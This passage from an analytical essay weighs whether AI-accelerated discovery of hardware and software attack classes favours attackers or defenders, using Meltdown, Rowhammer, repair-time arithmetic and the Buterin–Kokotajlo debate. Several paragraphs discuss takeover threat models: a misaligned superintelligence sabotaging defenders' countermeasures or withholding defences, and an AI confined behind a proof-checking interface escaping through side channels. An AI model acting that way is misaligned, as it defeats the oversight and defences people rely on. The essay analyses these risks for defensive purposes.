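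The parity argument is strongest for the few defenders who have already done all this, such as a well-run cloud provider or a laboratory with valuable secrets.

### One discovery can protect many defenders

A defender doesn't have to discover every new attack class itself. Most companies that installed the patches for Meltdown could never have found it. Intel and operating system developers produced those patches after Jann Horn and the other discoverers reported the flaw. For classes that somebody publishes or reports, defenders depend on the ability of the best discoverer willing to help them, wherever that person works.

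*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, another essay on Schneier's website, adds that a defender who finds a flaw can patch it and deny it to attackers forever, while an attacker who finds one keeps the advantage only until somebody else finds it too. But the essay also says that AI is not yet very good at patching. And "forever" is too strong for a new attack class, since the same mechanism can return in the next chip or through a route the patch didn't cover.

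Publishing an attack class also lets attackers learn of it who would not have found it alone. Publication therefore helps only the defenders who repair their systems and leaves the rest worse off than before. Defenders can't rely on publication either, because a discoverer may keep a class secret, as IBM did with differential cryptanalysis for about 16 years.

Defenders can also choose and inspect what they defend. A chip manufacturer can see the whole design, so it should find more leaks than an equally able outsider. But the defender is usually several parties. The manufacturer knows the design, the cloud company owns the chip, and the customer owns the secret. If the manufacturer decides that a leak is out of scope or too expensive to close, the customer's ability to find leaks won't help much unless they can move their data elsewhere.

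### When repair takes years

Step 5 equates finding an attack class in time with being safe from it. The defender still has to deploy a fix. The owner of a web service may be able to do that in an afternoon, but for hardware the delay can matter more than any plausible difference in skill between attacker and defender.

Suppose a cloud company and an equally capable attacker discover the same chip flaw on the same day, and software can't block it. The company tells the manufacturer at once, but the manufacturer needs two years to produce a corrected chip, and the company then replaces a fifth of its machines each year.

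| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Both sides discover the flaw |
| 1 September 2027 | The attacker has a working exploit |
| 1 March 2029 | The first corrected chips arrive |
| 1 March 2034 | The company retires the last old machine |

The average machine is exposed for four years and the last one for six and a half. If r is the time from discovery to complete repair and x is the time the attacker needs to build an exploit, the defender has to make the discovery earlier than the attacker by

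r − x.

Here r is seven years and x is six months. The company would therefore have needed to find the flaw by September 2020, so matching the attacker's ability to find it would have been far from enough.

Repairing software can take less time than developing an exploit. If a repair takes three months and an exploit takes six, the defender can make the discovery up to three months after the attacker and still finish the repair in time. But AI is shortening exploit development. Calif needed about five days to turn two macOS bugs into a root exploit. At that speed, if the repair still takes three months, the defender must make the discovery about 12 weeks before the attacker.

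AI can also speed up software repairs, though people still have to check and install them. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had human experts check the most severe reports first to avoid flooding developers. The reports were also only a few weeks old, so the figure is weak evidence of how many flaws developers will eventually fix.

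Seven years is not extreme for hardware. The row counters that defend against Rowhammer took ten years just to reach the DDR5 standard. The Meltdown fix took only about seven months because software could remove the kernel from the page table.

Manufacturers can prepare for unknown attack classes by letting software switch off a chip's prefetcher, flush its predictors or divide up its cache. If someone later finds a flaw in one of those parts, a software update can address it without new hardware, though the computer may become slower. Apple's M3, for example, lets software switch off the prefetcher that GoFetch exploits.

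### Buterin's case for defence

The best-known argument that defenders will win is *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario in which the most advanced AI system becomes so powerful that it can kill everyone by 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one side enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same.

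Buterin thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. If only an attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, they will find many bugs at first. But if such tools are openly available, developers will run them on every program before releasing it and fix what they find. Buterin expects some bugs to remain in unimportant software and where people find it hard to define what they want. He doesn't think either exception covers attacks that take control of a machine that keeps people alive.

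Buterin supports this with a chart of falling bug rates per thousand lines of code, which he had an AI research tool compile. The chart is weak evidence, and because it measures bugs, it doesn't show how many new attack classes remain to be found. His argument from consistency is better. If millions of superintelligent AI systems couldn't write code without such flaws, he says, we should doubt that they would be as powerful as the scenario claims. This argument applies to new code, which the defender's AI can write from scratch, but not to a chip already in the machine. He does say hardware standards must rise, and he wants manufacturers to design critical components so that others can verify them.

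By May 2026, Buterin had become more specific. *A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026) describes AI's skill at finding bugs as a serious but transitional problem. He expects software to split into a secure core, which developers keep small and use AI to prove correct, and a large insecure edge, which runs in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible. His examples of cores include operating-system kernels, Ethereum and, he hopes, hardware for work that doesn't need high performance.

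Buterin acknowledges that the proofs leave out some leaks. Proving that a circuit resists side channels requires a mathematical model of the attacker. One such model assumes that the attacker can read the values at a limited number of places in the circuit. It doesn't account for the fact that real signals can also depend on how a value changes, so a single measurement may reveal something about both the old value and the new one.

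A smaller core should have fewer attack classes, which lowers the threshold in the three-set model. But the edge usually runs on the same processor as the core, which leaves the core open to attacks like Spectre and Rowhammer even if its code is proved correct. The core therefore also needs separate hardware, or a processor that can isolate it from the edge.

### A six-month lead

Kokotajlo (2025), replying to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with a well-behaved superintelligence could foil any particular plan of attack if it prepared carefully. But he thinks a six-month lead is probably too large to overcome, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy that the defenders' AI had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader.

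This is close to the parity argument, and the formula for repair time helps to judge it. If the leader finds a class some time before the best defender does, its access lasts for

lead + r − x.

The size of the lead matters a good deal for software but hardly at all for the chip flaw above. If a software flaw takes three months to repair and almost no time to exploit, shortening the lead from six months to three reduces the leader's access from nine months to six. For the chip flaw, the same change reduces the last machine's exposure from 7 years to 6.75.

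Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, answered Kokotajlo that six months seems fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. That may be right about factories and weapons, but with a chip flaw, slow construction hurts the defender, who has to replace hardware while the attacker only has to write a program. Buterin could reply that a world that covers its fields with factories by 2030, as in the scenario, could also replace its chips quickly.

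Other commenters challenged the assumption that defenders will have good AI. Abram Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* the best AI systems are all in one coalition, so the AI that people ask for defences is on the attacker's side and could fail to produce the defence that matters. He also thought a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can list. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people build defences in advance even when they can. He asked, for example, why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that AI had encouraged.

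Demski's first objection is serious for the scenario, but it concerns whom the AI serves and would apply even if every attack class were already known. His second is harder to test and amounts to saying that F(a) will always contain something outside C(d), which is the claim in dispute. Yudkowsky's objection has better support in the history of hardware, where row counters and shadow stacks both arrived many years after they were conceived.

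### Proofs for a period, and proofs about physics

Dougherty, who works on using formal proofs to protect AI infrastructure, takes a position between Buterin and his critics. Dougherty's *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* distinguishes two ways a system can fail: the program doesn't meet its specification, or the specification doesn't capture what people need. Proofs prevent the first failure, but an attacker can still exploit the second, along with side channels.

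Dougherty therefore treats proofs as one imperfect layer of defense among several. He suggests, for example, confining an AI behind an interface that accepts code only if the AI also proves that the code meets a specification written by its overseers. He thinks an arbitrary superintelligence could probably still get out through side channels. But he bets that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, so that for some time easily produced proofs can protect systems that would otherwise take too much work to verify.

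In the three-set model, this means some classes stay open but are too difficult for the attackers of the period. This claim is more modest than the claim of a permanent threshold, and easier to believe. It could be wrong if AI learned to find side channels sooner than Dougherty expects. AI has found new leaks of familiar kinds but apparently no new class of hardware attack, so the known results don't settle this.

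Steve Omohundro, who has written with the physicist Max Tegmark about provably safe systems, also wants to close the remaining gap. He regards the existing fixes for Rowhammer as improvised and thinks a full solution will probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers could use this model to identify every dangerous pattern of memory access, then translate programs into equivalent ones that provably never produce those patterns. He expects AI to make such proofs fast and cheap to produce, and a simple program to check them.

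If it worked, this would block whole groups of physical attacks before anyone discovered them. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such plans only shift the difficulty to showing that the model matches a partly unknown reality. His main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which he thinks would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

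The objection still has some force for a memory chip, although a chip is a much easier case than the human body because people designed it and can measure it. Researchers discovered RowPress and ColumnDisturb long after engineers thought they understood how rows disturb each other, and a model written before those discoveries would probably have left them out. Tiny manufacturing variations also make individual cells differ, so the model would need safe margins for the weakest cell. Physical modelling can add classes to C(d), but again only experiments can show whether it has added all of them.

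### Does the leading AI bring power?

If defenders had to match attackers' ability to find new attack classes, whoever had the best AI could break into everyone else's computers and nobody could break into theirs. Buterin worries about a version of this. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case as a sudden leap that lets one actor find all the other improvements before anyone else and then take over. In his 2025 essay, he also concedes that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up.

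A lead in finding new attack classes would usually bring limited power. A new class often works on only some hardware, as Meltdown did, and many hardware attacks are slow or require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine. A government or company with such an attack could steal valuable keys from shared servers, but it couldn't switch off a rival's isolated control systems. An attack that changes memory, like Rowhammer, could do more damage wherever the attacker can run a program.

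The AI leader's advantage would be greatest if the rest of the world used one kind of chip, ran outsiders' code on the same hardware as its secrets, and could not change the hardware's behaviour through software. Governments and companies can change all three conditions without having the best AI.

A leading AI company also has the power to decide who gets to repair their systems first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could fix important software before others had similar models. This is sensible if the repairs take months, but it leaves out everyone outside the group. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the hope that defects are finite and good AI will find them all, and asks who guarantees that the good AI defends everyone.

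Buterin proposes spreading the technology so that no single actor gets far ahead. This should work for organisations that can act on what the tools find. But wide access could make things worse for the companies in Murphy and Stone's survey that take more than two weeks to install an update, because criminals would start using the new tools long before they did. Giving defenders early access and then releasing the tools more widely is a reasonable compromise, provided that the early group includes the people who maintain the software that everyone else depends on.
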